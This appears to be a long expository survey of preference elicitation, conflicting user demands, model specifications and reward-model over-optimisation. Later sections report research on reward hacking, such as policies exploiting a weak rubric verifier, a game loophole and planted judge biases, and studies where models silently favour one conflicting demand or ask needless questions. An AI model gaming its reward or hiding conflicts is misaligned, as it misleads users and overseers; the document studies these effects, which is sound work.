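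A system can combine these approaches by proposing repairs and letting the user choose. *A Negotiation-Aware Hybrid LLM Framework for Intent Interpretation and Service Discovery* (Meflah, Brabra and Gaaloul, 2026) describes one for cloud computing, where customers rent computers and software over the internet. If a customer asks for a local network link between machines in different regions, which no provider can supply, the system might suggest a different kind of connection or moving both machines to one region. A language model writes the options, favouring small changes, and the customer picks one for each conflict. The system then checks again, since a repair can create a new conflict. Ordinary software matches the request to the providers' catalogues, which prevents the language model from offering services that don't exist. On 70 requests, the system detected conflicts better than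 language models prompted directly.

Meflah and colleagues distinguish demands that no provider could meet, demands that contradict each other, and demands that merely have no match in the current catalogues. The tenant's conflict belongs to the third group. A flat that meets all three demands could come on the market next week, so the tenant might prefer to wait.

A user may also want to know why the system rejected an alternative. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* answers such questions by adding two demands, that the result be the user's alternative and that it be as good as the recommended option, and then looking for a conflict. If the tenant asks "Why not Q?" while the 20-minute limit is still strict, the conflict involves that limit. If the limit has become a penalty, Q is allowed, and the conflict arises only because Q scores worse than P.

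### Misreadings, changes of mind and rare situations

Before asking the tenant to give something up, the designer should check that the conflict is real. "A 20-minute commute" could mean the whole journey or only the time on the train. If 17 of Q's 35 minutes are spent walking and waiting, Q meets all the demands under the second reading.

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a way to catch such ambiguities. A language model translates each requirement into logic several times, and a solver compares the translations. If two differ, the solver produces a case on which they disagree, as Q does for the commute. The language model uses these cases to rewrite the requirement until all the translations agree, and the user reviews the new wording. If the requirements contradict one another, the solver identifies a conflicting subset.

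*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) asks the user about unclear wording before translating it into signal temporal logic, a language for requirements about measured quantities over time, such as a car's speed. The system first looks for missing details, then for phrases with several readings. In the paper's example, the user writes that if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between 10 and 150 seconds, signal x₂ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The system asks how much x₂ should decrease and when the 30 seconds start. The user replies that x₂ should decrease by 0.5, starting when x₁ first exceeds 0.2.

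In a human evaluation, this process clarified 93.8% of the defective requirements. But clear wording does not guarantee a correct formula. The final formula in the example requires x₂ to stay below 0.5 for the first 30 seconds of the run, regardless of when x₁ exceeds 0.2, and does not require x₂ to decrease. A user who can't read the logic would need to see a concrete case to notice the mistake.

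A new demand may also replace an old one. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) distinguishes explicit revisions from implicit conflicts. If the tenant says "Forget the second bedroom", the system should update the list. If the tenant agrees to a one-bedroom flat and later mentions that their brother is moving in, the two statements clash, but the tenant hasn't withdrawn either.

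Sometimes it is unclear how far a new request is meant to override an earlier one. Tang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of their emails without senders' names, for privacy, and then asks who sent one of the messages. The user may be making a single exception or may no longer care about the rule. An assistant could answer this question without assuming that it can include names in the next summary.

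Other demands are compatible most of the time and clash only in particular circumstances. Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm*, use the example of a pump in a mine. The pump should run when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and stop when there is methane, to prevent an explosion. These goals conflict only if high water and methane occur together. Software engineers call such a situation a boundary condition. It has to meet three requirements:

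- In that situation, given the known facts about the system, the goals cannot all hold.
- Dropping any one goal removes the contradiction.
- The condition is not just a restatement of the goals' failure, such as "the pump breaks one of its rules".

An ordinary solver finds no conflict between the two pump rules, because both are easy to satisfy when the water is low. A program has to search for the situations in which they conflict, called boundary conditions. Zhong and colleagues' method starts with a candidate situation and makes small changes to its formula, such as replacing "always" with "at some time". On nearly all of 16 test cases, it found about ten times as many boundary conditions as two earlier methods. Many of these overlap, so the aim is to find the most general ones. For example, "high water and methane occur together at some time" covers every case in which they always occur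 together.

The tenant could create a similar problem by telling an assistant to accept any suitable flat within an hour, but never to accept one without consulting their partner. The instructions conflict if a suitable flat appears while the partner is on a plane. The assistant may not have time to ask the tenant then, so the tenant should decide in advance which instruction takes priority.

### Ask, relax or act

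A conflict calls for a different response from a missing detail, and some missing details need no response at all. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, turn this into a rule. Let p be a complete set of preferences that fits everything the user has said, and let Γ(p) be the set of options that would be acceptable if p were correct. The system should then:

- act, if at least one option belongs to Γ(p) for every possible p;
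- ask, if every Γ(p) contains an option but no option belongs to all of them;
- relax, if no option satisfies the demands, by proposing the cheapest permitted change and an option that it makes available.

The rule works the same way when the uncertainty is about the objective, for example whether a group wants to maximise its members' total satisfaction or help the worst-off member.

Suppose the tenant's three demands are fixed, but the designer doesn't know whether the tenant would rather save money or time once they are met:

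| Flats available | Best if money matters more | Best if time matters more | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,100 and 12 minutes; £1,190 and 18 minutes (both two-bedroom) | The first | The first | Act: recommend the first |
| £1,050 and 19 minutes; £1,190 and 8 minutes (both two-bedroom) | The first | The second | Ask which matters more |
| P, Q and R | None | None | Relax a demand |

The rule ignores how much is at stake. If two flats differed by £1 and one minute, it would still require a question, whereas a system that weighed the value of information against the burden of answering would pick one. The rule also assumes that the system knows which changes are permitted and how undesirable each one is. For P, Q and R, how undesirable a change is depends on how the tenant feels about money, travel and space, so relaxing a demand usually means asking a question as well.

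Li and colleagues tested language models on 4,320 tasks involving flats, meetings, the allocation of objects and stable matching, which pairs members of two groups so that no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. The tasks came in groups of six, with one pair each for uncertain preferences, uncertain objectives and demands that might be impossible. In each pair, the model should act on one task and ask the user or relax a demand on the other. Each task had only one possible source of difficulty, so the test doesn't cover a user who is both vague and too demanding.

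GPT-6 Astra chose the right response in 92.57% of tasks, and got all six tasks right in 65% of groups. The second figure is lower mainly because the model can make a mistake on any of the six. If errors were independent, it would get all six right in about 63% of groups.

Both models made most of their mistakes on tasks where they should have acted: 303 of 321 for Astra and 468 of 551 for Claude 5 Sonnet. Astra intervened needlessly in 14% of such tasks, but chose the wrong response in under 1% of the tasks that needed a question or a repair. The models were good at noticing that something was missing, but less good at checking whether it mattered.

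The required answer format had a surprisingly large effect. On half of the tasks, Li and colleagues compared the original prompts with two more explicit versions. One specified every field that the answer had to contain. The other also asked for evidence, such as the acceptable options under each possible set of preferences. An answer counted as fully correct if it also contained a valid option, question or repair:

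| Model | Original: right response, fully correct | Explicit fields: right response, fully correct | Fields and evidence: right response, fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6%, 50.8% | 94.6%, 94.4% | 97.6%, 97.5% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 85.7%, 32.2% | 90.6%, 87.1% | 94.2%, 91.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1%, 50.8% | 95.8%, 95.8% | 97.0%, 97.0% |

The large gains in fully correct answers partly reflect unclear instructions in the original prompts. In the full test, Astra correctly decided to relax a demand in all 720 tasks that called for it, but the checking program rejected every answer because the chosen option was missing from the expected field. Some answers had put it in a different field, and the prompt had not consistently specified which to use. Unclear instructions less easily explain the improvement in choosing the right response. That improvement may have occurred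 because listing the acceptable options under each set of preferences makes the model carry out the comparison that the rule requires. Reminding models that they could ask or relax a demand made little difference once the fields were explicit.

Astra also followed through well, correctly completing 99% of 540 tasks in a separate test. Each task needed a question or a repair, and Astra had to choose an option after receiving feedback that followed its first response.

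### Whether models tell the user

Li and colleagues prompted models to choose between acting, asking and relaxing a requirement, but most users just state their demands and expect an answer. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied how models respond when demands stated this way conflict. It added contradictory demands to 100 writing and question-answering requests, for example asking for at least ten sentences in an email that had to have exactly five.

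When asked directly whether a request contained a conflict, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had an average F1 score of 87.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score, 91.5%. F1 combines the share of conflicts that a model finds with the share of its reported conflicts that are real. A model that always answered "yes" would score about 67%, so 87.3% is good, but Claude may still report some conflicts that don't exist.

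When simply given requests with one or two conflicts, Claude 4.5 Sonnet told the user about them only 45% of the time. In 36% of cases it asked what to do, and in 9% it explained the conflict and resolved it without asking. The other models mentioned conflicts less often, and GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude models and GPT-4o were more likely to mention conflicts when a request contained more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 32% of the time with one or two conflicts and 64% of the time with five or six.

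When a model's output didn't mention that two demands contradicted each other, it tended to follow the later one. This gives the later demand strict priority, which the user didn't choose. Someone who lists demands from most to least important may get an answer that fails to meet the most important one, and won't know unless they check the answer against the list.

Telling models to look for conflicts helped, but also caused false alarms:

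| Model | Asked about a real conflict, without the extra prompt | With it | Asked about a conflict that wasn't there, with the extra prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

Suppose one request in 20 contains a conflict. In 1,000 requests, GPT-4o with the extra prompt would ask about a conflict in 48 of the 50 requests that had one, and in about 380 of the 950 that didn't. Users would soon learn to ignore its warnings. Prompting a model to look for problems probably makes it more likely to report them even where there are none, which would also explain Astra's needless questions and repairs.

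Broader instructions can conflict too. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, told models to adopt two opposing roles at once, such as a risk-taker and a cautious person, or a buyer and a seller. Neither role had priority. They tested five small or mid-sized models: Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each model answered ordinary questions, such as whether to bet a day's income on a horse race, and was also asked directly whether the roles were compatible:

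| Response | Direct question | Ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| States that the roles are incompatible | 33% | 7% |
| Mentions a tension between them | 63% | 43% |
| Mentions neither | 4% | 50% |

When asked directly, the models reported the conflict in 96% of checks, but half of their answers to ordinary tasks never mentioned it. The direct question may have prompted some of those reports. Every pair of roles was chosen to conflict, so the study can't show how often models would report a tension between compatible roles. Even so, a failure to detect the conflict probably doesn't explain such a wide gap alone.

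The model took one side in 45% of the task answers, offered a compromise in 30%, gave separate answers for the two roles in 23% and refused in 2%. Another language model rated how far each answer leaned, and placed 35% of the compromises away from the midpoint. When the roles were buyer and seller, 62% of the compromises favoured the buyer. A user who saw only one such answer would have no reason to suspect that the model consistently leaned that way.

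The wording of the instructions also changed how the models dealt with the conflict. Naming the roles separately led to more two-part answers, while merging their traits into one description led to more one-sided answers. Newer and larger models may behave differently from these five.

Conflicts that develop over a conversation are harder to spot. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a trip for their wife and children that avoids crowds, and later requests a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. The researchers tested 16 models from 2026 on a small set of such conversations. On average, the models mentioned the conflict 19.8% of the time, and the best did so 31.7% of the time. When asked to classify the latest message as normal, a revision or a conflict, the models identified 25% of the conflicts on average. GPT-5.5 mentioned 30% of the conflicts in its replies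 but identified only 11.7% when classifying messages, so the two tests don't measure quite the same ability.

Some of these conflicts are debatable. For example, the parents might have arranged a babysitter, making a question about the jazz show unnecessary. Still, the results suggest that detecting a contradiction between two explicit numbers is much easier than noticing that a new plan doesn't suit the people it is for. Training can help, as a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, did better than Claude Opus 4.8 on the full benchmark after training on 2,487 artificial examples.

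An assistant could also raise a conflict while the user is still writing. *Interactive Prompting Assistant* (Le, Le-Anh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who specifies that customers can buy from an online shop without an account, then writes that every order must be linked to the customer's account. If the assistant asks about this immediately, the developer can fix it before adding more features that depend on accounts. To keep costs down, a small model reads the text as the user types and calls a larger one only when it detects a likely problem.

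On 100 programming tasks with simulated authors, adding this assistant to clarification at the end raised the share of problems the authors addressed by 4.5 to 13 percentage points. It was more useful for reminding authors of missing requirements than for fixing contradictions or ambiguities. A real developer might lose their train of thought when interrupted, but the simulated authors didn't.

### Contradictions in model specifications

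Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale when they write specifications, documents that set out how a model should behave. A specification may require a model to respect a user's wishes and also to protect the user's interests, and only an unusual request will show that the model can't always do both. The principles are written in ordinary prose, so developers can't give them directly to a solver.

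In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between models as a warning sign of such requests. They paired values from a list of 3,307 and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. In other versions of the requests, the user strongly favoured one value.

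Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 of these requests. Claude 4 Opus scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the spread of the scores measured disagreement between the models. They diverged widely on more than 70,000 requests.

Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, with three language models judging the answers by majority vote. The judges found that all five answers broke the specification in 0.7% of cases where the answers were similar, and in 9.7% of cases where they differed greatly. If five very different answers all break the specification, there may be no answer that satisfies it, just as no flat met the tenant's demands.

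This is indirect evidence, because all five models could also share the same fault. Zhang and colleagues therefore read some of the cases themselves, and found principles that directly contradicted each other and passages open to several interpretations. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time. They often disagreed because they interpreted a principle differently, so some of the apparent violations are disputes about what the specification means.

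In other cases, the models gave very different answers and the judges accepted all of them. Here the specification has the opposite problem, since it permits many answers and gives too little guidance on which is best. Adding examples or more precise definitions can fix this. To fix a direct contradiction, the specification's writers have to decide in advance which principle takes priority, because a model can't consult them during a conversation.

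## Using a learned utility function outside the conditions it was learned in

The tenant answered questions about a few flats in one city during one month. A letting service might use the resulting utility function a year later on hundreds of other flats, some far more remote than any the tenant was asked about. How well the function works then depends on how the new flats differ from the original ones.

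### Five kinds of new case

| What is new | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A combination of familiar attributes | High rent and a long commute together, when every flat in the questions had only one of these drawbacks | The tenant can bear either but not both |
| A value outside the range asked about | A 90-minute commute, when the longest in the questions was 40 minutes | The burden may grow faster beyond 40 minutes |
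| An attribute nobody mentioned | Damp | The score ignores it |
| An option made to score well | A landlord who knows the formula divides a living room to create a second "bedroom" | The attribute no longer measures what the tenant wanted |
| The user's wishes | The tenant starts working from home | The old answers describe preferences the tenant no longer has |

Each kind needs a different check. Software can detect a value outside the range by comparing it with the highest and lowest values in the questions. Checking for new combinations is little use because almost every combination is new; 1,000 pairwise comparisons cover at most 2,000 of the nearly ten million combinations of ten five-level attributes. An attribute that nobody scored cannot be detected from the data. An option built to score well often scores higher than anything the user has judged, which is a warning sign. Software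 can detect a change in the user's wishes only if the user keeps giving answers.

### Two penalties that agree up to 40 minutes

Suppose the designer considers two penalties for a commute of t minutes. The straight penalty is t. The steep penalty is t up to 40 minutes and t + (t − 40)²/10 beyond that.

| Commute | Straight penalty | Steep penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 20 | 20 |
| 40 minutes | 40 | 40 |
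| 50 minutes | 50 | 60 |
| 90 minutes | 90 | 340 |

If avoiding one penalty point is worth £5 a month to the tenant, the two formulas can lead to opposite recommendations. Suppose a flat 90 minutes from work costs £400 a month less than an otherwise identical flat 40 minutes away. Under the straight penalty, the extra 50 minutes are equivalent to losing £250 a month, so the tenant is £150 a month better off in the distant flat. Under the steep penalty, they are equivalent to losing £1,500 a month, so the tenant is £1,100 a month worse off there.

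Answers about commutes of up to 40 minutes can't show which formula is right, however many the designer collects, because both formulas give every such answer the same probability. Testing the formulas on set-aside answers from the same range doesn't help either. Many other formulas also fit, including one where the penalty levels off after an hour, as it might for a tenant who can work on the train.

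A single question about a 90-minute commute would do far more to distinguish between the formulas. It is also better than a question about a 50-minute commute, where the formulas differ by only £50 a month and a random error in the answer could hide the difference. But a tenant who has never commuted 90 minutes has to imagine it, and may do so inaccurately.

### What fills the gap

Every method gives some answer for the 90-minute flat, so something other than data must supply it.

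An additive utility function scores every new combination of attributes, but it gives the wrong score for a tenant who can tolerate one drawback but not two. The additive form also doesn't determine the scores for commutes longer than 40 minutes, because the local score for commuting can have any shape. If the designer makes it a straight line, that choice determines the scores for longer commutes.

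The choice of features determines which new options a learned utility function scores the same. If the only feature is travel time, a 90-minute trip on a quiet train gets the same score as a 90-minute trip on three buses.

The weight each formula keeps depends on the prior, so the same answers from the tenant can lead to different recommendations. If the designer thinks the two penalties are equally likely, the average penalty for 90 minutes is 215, the longer journey costs the tenant £875 on average, and the designer recommends the nearer flat. If past tenants suggest a 95% chance that the penalty is straight, the average penalty is 102.5, the journey costs about £313, and the designer recommends the distant flat.

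A language model can use general knowledge about people to fill gaps in a user's stated preferences. For example, it can predict that most tenants would hate a 90-minute commute even if the conversation never mentioned commuting. That prediction is useful for a typical tenant but misleading for one who likes working on trains. This general knowledge may explain why CLIPR's written rules had no clear advantage over a plain transcript in unfamiliar scenarios, since a language model had to apply the preferences to the new scenarios in both cases.

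### Early tests on games and simulated robots

A learned reward can fit its training data almost perfectly for the wrong reason. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) tested for this by giving reward functions scenes that would not normally occur. In one grid world, an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal square and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a network on the correct rewards, so the training data contained no human error. The network predicted rewards well on ordinary scenes. But when they deleted the goal from the picture, it predicted a reward close to 1, and when they added a second goal, it predicted about 0 even though the agent had reached one of them. The network had learned to predict a high reward when no goal was visible, because an agent standing on the goal covers it up.

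In the video game Seaquest, the reward network relied mostly on the score display, because it could detect a change in the digits without learning anything about the game. In Breakout, it relied on the ball instead, because the score display updates one step too late to help.

Surprisingly, these errors often did little harm. In the grid with two goals, the faulty reward was about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so an agent trained on it still went to a goal. An agent trained on the Seaquest reward with the display removed also did roughly as well as one might hope, although the reward had become very noisy. Such an error matters only if it changes which behaviour earns the most reward. For example, Michaud and colleagues note that if some object made all the goals vanish, the agent would go straight to that object.

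Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, tried to extrapolate on purpose. Their method, D-REX, learns a reward from mediocre demonstrations and uses it to do better than the demonstrator:

1. It trains a program to imitate the demonstrations.
2. It makes the imitator act at random some of the time, at several levels from almost never to always.
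3. It assumes that noisier behaviour is worse, which gives a ranking without asking anybody.
4. It fits a reward to the ranking with the same kind of loss as a reward model, then trains a new program to maximise it.

The ranking runs from terrible to mediocre, and the learned reward extrapolates beyond it to better behaviour. Counting the best of three training runs, D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine games and simulated robot tasks. In Breakout it scored 95 on average, against 59 for the best demonstration. In Pong it did much worse than the best demonstration, scoring −9.5 against 14. In Q\*bert it scored over 22,500 against 850 by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. This is a great success by the game's own scoring, but someone who had demonstrated ordinary play might not see it that way.

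Brown and colleagues also proved when such extrapolation must succeed. Let e be the largest error in the learned reward in any state, and suppose the new program visits the same features as the best possible one. It is then certain to beat the demonstrator if

best possible total − demonstrator's total > 2e/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and an error of at most 0.01, the right-hand side is 2. If each step can earn up to 1, the total can be at most 100, so a small shortfall between the demonstrator and the best possible performance is enough. The difficulty is that e covers every state, including those that no demonstration reached, so nobody can check it from the demonstrations.

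### Carrying an intention over to new objects

A more recent method, *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), uses a language model to determine what counts as similar. For example, a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush. The language model compares the demonstrations with ordinary robot movements in the same scene and generates a description of what the person seems to want, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot later encounters a new object, the language model classifies it as relevant or irrelevant to that intention. The robot then uses the same learned reward function, scoring a relevant object as though it were the paintbrush and an irrelevant one as a distraction.

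GIFT uses a language model to judge which objects are similar given the user's intention. It matches a paintbrush with modelling clay, whereas comparing by appearance gives a dish scrubber and comparing by wording gives a toothbrush. Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, measuring how often the learned reward scored the better of two robot movements higher. They compared it with methods that matched objects by image, by description, or by asking the same language model without telling it the intention. GIFT improved on the next-best method by 20% for packing a backpack and putting things in a drawer, and by 7% for carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. Results were similar on a physical robot arm for two of the tasks, but most of the evidence comes from demonstrations that the researchers generated from a known goal.

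The person never states their intention in GIFT, so the language model can get it wrong. Packing a paintbrush also fits "set aside painting supplies", which would exclude the clay. This is a verbal version of the commuting problem, because both intentions fit the demonstrations but imply different choices for the next object. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may pick the wrong level of generality, and that GIFT does not yet abstain when uncertain. Scoring every relevant object like the paintbrush also ignores how those objects differ from it. For example, an open pot of paint is an art supply, but it shouldn't be packed on its side in a backpack.

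### Reward models and unfamiliar preferences

Reward models for chatbots constantly face new cases, because every prompt and reply is slightly different. Zhou and Li (2026) built the benchmark *RMGAP* to test whether such models can adjust to different preferences. They took ordinary requests, such as a definition of "armed robbery", and had language models write four replies to each, in contrasting styles. For every reply, a language model then wrote a version of the request that only that reply would suit. One version asked for a precise legal definition, and another for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four replies, with three wordings of each request.

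The most accurate of the 24 reward models picked the right reply out of four 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best result on pairs was 69.97%, compared with 50% for guessing. If mistakes on different pairs were independent, a model with 70% accuracy on pairs would prefer the right reply to all three others only 34% of the time, so the mistakes must cluster on particular requests.

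Rewording a request also changed the rankings. The model with 49.27% accuracy was a large language model that Zhou and Li asked to rank all four replies. It gave the same ranking for all three wordings only 16% of the time. A much smaller model trained to score each reply was almost as accurate, at 49.16%, and gave the same ranking 58% of the time. The measure is strict, since swapping the two worst replies counts as a change, but 16% is still low for requests that mean the same thing.

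Zhou and Li filtered out poor replies, so the models had to match style to request, whereas developers mostly train them to recognise quality in general. The low accuracy therefore doesn't show that reward models can't tell good replies from bad ones. Language models wrote all the requests and replies, and real users may express their wishes more or less clearly than the language models did. Zhou and Li also did not check whether a reward model that does well on the benchmark trains a better chatbot.

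### When the search finds the errors

Errors in a learned utility function matter more when a program searches for the highest-scoring cases than when somebody else chooses the cases, as in the tests so far. The search tends to find cases that the function overrates. Researchers call the result over-optimisation when the learned score keeps rising while the true utility stalls or falls.

Very rare errors are enough. Suppose the true utilities of a chatbot's replies follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores 999 replies in 1,000 exactly right. The remaining one contains something that fools it, so it gets a score of 10 when its utility is −5. The system generates several replies and sends the one with the highest score, which developers call best-of-N selection:

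| Replies to choose from | Average score of the reply sent | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | −2.0 |

With 1,000 replies, there is a 63% chance that the reward model badly overrates at least one, in which case the system always sends such a reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes more generally that a reward can be accurate on average over the comparisons and still fail once a program optimises it, because optimisation concentrates on replies whose scores are far too high.

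Not every error in a reward model makes it harmful to choose from more replies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a reward model that scores every reply too high by the same amount. It still ranks the replies perfectly, so choosing from more of them does no harm. The same paper cites work showing that, as optimization increases, true reward can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

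### How far a given amount of data will stretch

In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimisation using a large reward model in place of human raters. True reward first rose roughly with the square root of how far the policy had moved from its starting point, then declined. They had no clear formula for how this depended on the number of comparisons, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

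Their argument treats the true rewards of replies as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of n draws is then about σ·√(2·log n) above the average when n is large. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies. If only a fraction p of these could answer the prompt in hand, the data cannot help a system do better than picking the best of about 2pM replies. A limit K on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy has a similar effect, restricting the system to roughly the best of e^K. The possible gain is therefore at most

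σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Increasing K beyond the logarithm of the amount of relevant data brings no benefit and may do harm. Where the amount of data is the limit, adding more increases the gain, but very slowly. Doubling the gain requires raising 2pM to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of a user and trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The smaller models then chose among up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest model, the best gain at each amount of data closely followed √(log M), with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.571 for a straight line. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 0.990. The pattern held when simulated noise reversed a third of the labels.

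Choosing the best of 8,192 replies corresponds to a K of about 8, for which the formula gives roughly 1,500 relevant comparisons. A developer can't apply this number directly, because p is a simplification that nobody can measure for a real chatbot. The experiment also added new prompts whenever it added comparisons, so it doesn't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more prompts. Its simulated user was a neural network, which may share some blind spots with the smaller networks that learned from it.

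### A checklist that leaves things out

Some developers replace a single score with a rubric, a checklist written for each prompt. Another AI model, the verifier, marks whether a reply meets each item. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model this way on medical and scientific questions. Three stronger models from different companies then marked the same replies against the same rubrics.

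Training against a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, increasingly exploited the verifier's mistakes. Early in the medical run, all three strong models rejected 39% of the items the verifier had newly credited, and by the end they rejected 65%. The verifier often gave credit when a reply met only half of a two-part item or mentioned the right topic without making the required point. With a stronger verifier, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

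Using a stronger verifier in training did not correct for what the rubrics omitted. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three strong models compare replies from before and after training with the stronger verifier. On medical prompts, the three models favoured the trained model 85.8% of the time when they used the rubric, but favoured the original model 78.4% of the time when they judged overall quality without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

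About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a reply for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The replies grew longer and contained more false claims. This combines two kinds of novelty from the table at the start, because optimisation produced replies unlike the original ones, and these differed most in attributes that the rubric barely mentioned. The study can't prove that the imbalance was the cause, and all its judges were AI models, but a rubric that rewards ten facts and doesn't penalise an eleventh, false one would probably have this effect.

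Training can take much longer to exploit some errors than others. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in AI judges. Training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. A short test run that shows no exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a longer run won't show any.

### Several reward models and a penalty for doubt

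If several reward models agree about ordinary replies and disagree about a strange one, their disagreement can serve as a warning. Suppose three models give a reply 8, 8 and 2. The average is 6, which beats a rival that all three score at 5.5. The cautious formula in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* can reverse this. When the scores are close together relative to T, it is approximately

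average − variance/(2T).

The variance of 8, 8 and 2 is 8, so with T = 4 the reply gets about 5 and the rival wins.

If all three models had given the strange reply an 8, the formula would have subtracted nothing. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews evidence that reward models do share errors in this way. Models that differ from the earliest stage of training, when they learn from large amounts of text, remain more reliable under optimisation than models that share this stage and differ only in the final one. But even the more varied groups share some errors, which optimisation can still exploit.

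Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity with a single reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal signals for typical replies. Its predictions are poor for replies unlike those it trained on, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the score. They tested this on questions with known answers, which avoids relying on another AI model as the judge. A small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, produced up to 512 answers per question. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the chosen answer was right, first at the best number of answers and then at 512:

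| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: school maths | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
| MATH-500: harder maths | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard: varied reasoning | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, where Yu and colleagues had trained the small network. On the other two tests, the best approach was to ignore the reward model and pick the most typical answer, which is good evidence that the reward model's scores were misleading on those tests. The penalty favours typical answers, so it works when the usual answer is right but would count against an unusual answer that was better.

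### Stopping early

A developer can also limit the search by keeping K small or ending training before the true reward falls. It is hard to know when to stop, because the learned score keeps rising. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak verifier, performance on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but the learned score showed no sign of a problem.

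They propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the trained model write replies with the rubric in view, then compare the probabilities it assigns to those replies with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the model absorbs the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it was narrowest within 100 steps of the point where the strong models' marks peaked. Because those marks also follow the rubric, the signal shows when to stop training to limit exploitation of the verifier, but it doesn't protect against a bad rubric.

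Methods without a separate reward model also need limits on how far the policy moves from its starting point. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites findings that DPO, one such method, deteriorates similarly as the policy moves further away.

As in the lava example, the drawback of all these forms of caution is that they avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. A worst-case planner rejects the flat with the 90-minute commute even for the tenant who loves trains.

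### Asking again

The designer can calculate the value of asking a new question about the distant flat. If the two penalties are equally likely, the best choice without asking is the nearer flat. A correct answer would let the designer switch to the distant flat half the time, for a gain of £150 a month, so the question is worth £75 a month on average, which easily justifies a minute of the tenant's time. It makes sense to ask a new question when an option lies outside the range of the earlier questions and its ranking depends on which of the remaining utility functions is right.

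Developers can likewise collect new comparisons for a reward model, using replies from the current optimised policy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model this way slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time. Aouad and colleagues' formula assumes that developers choose the comparisons in advance, so it doesn't rule out better results from choosing them during training.

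Choosing useful comparisons is difficult. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* describes a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing the comparisons that several language reward models were most uncertain about worked no better than choosing at random. Christiano and colleagues had mixed results with a similar rule on games and robots. Models trained on the same data may agree on the cases that they all get wrong.

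Stuart Armstrong's proposal, often called value extrapolation, addresses this by deliberately generating several utility functions that all fit the existing evidence but extend it in different directions. The system then finds a case where they disagree and asks the user which was meant. In the grid world, one candidate would reward standing on the goal and another would reward any scene with no goal in view. A picture with the goal deleted separates them, and anyone could say which is right. For the tenant, the case is the 90-minute flat. The designer should ask about the flat itself, since few people could choose between two formulas.

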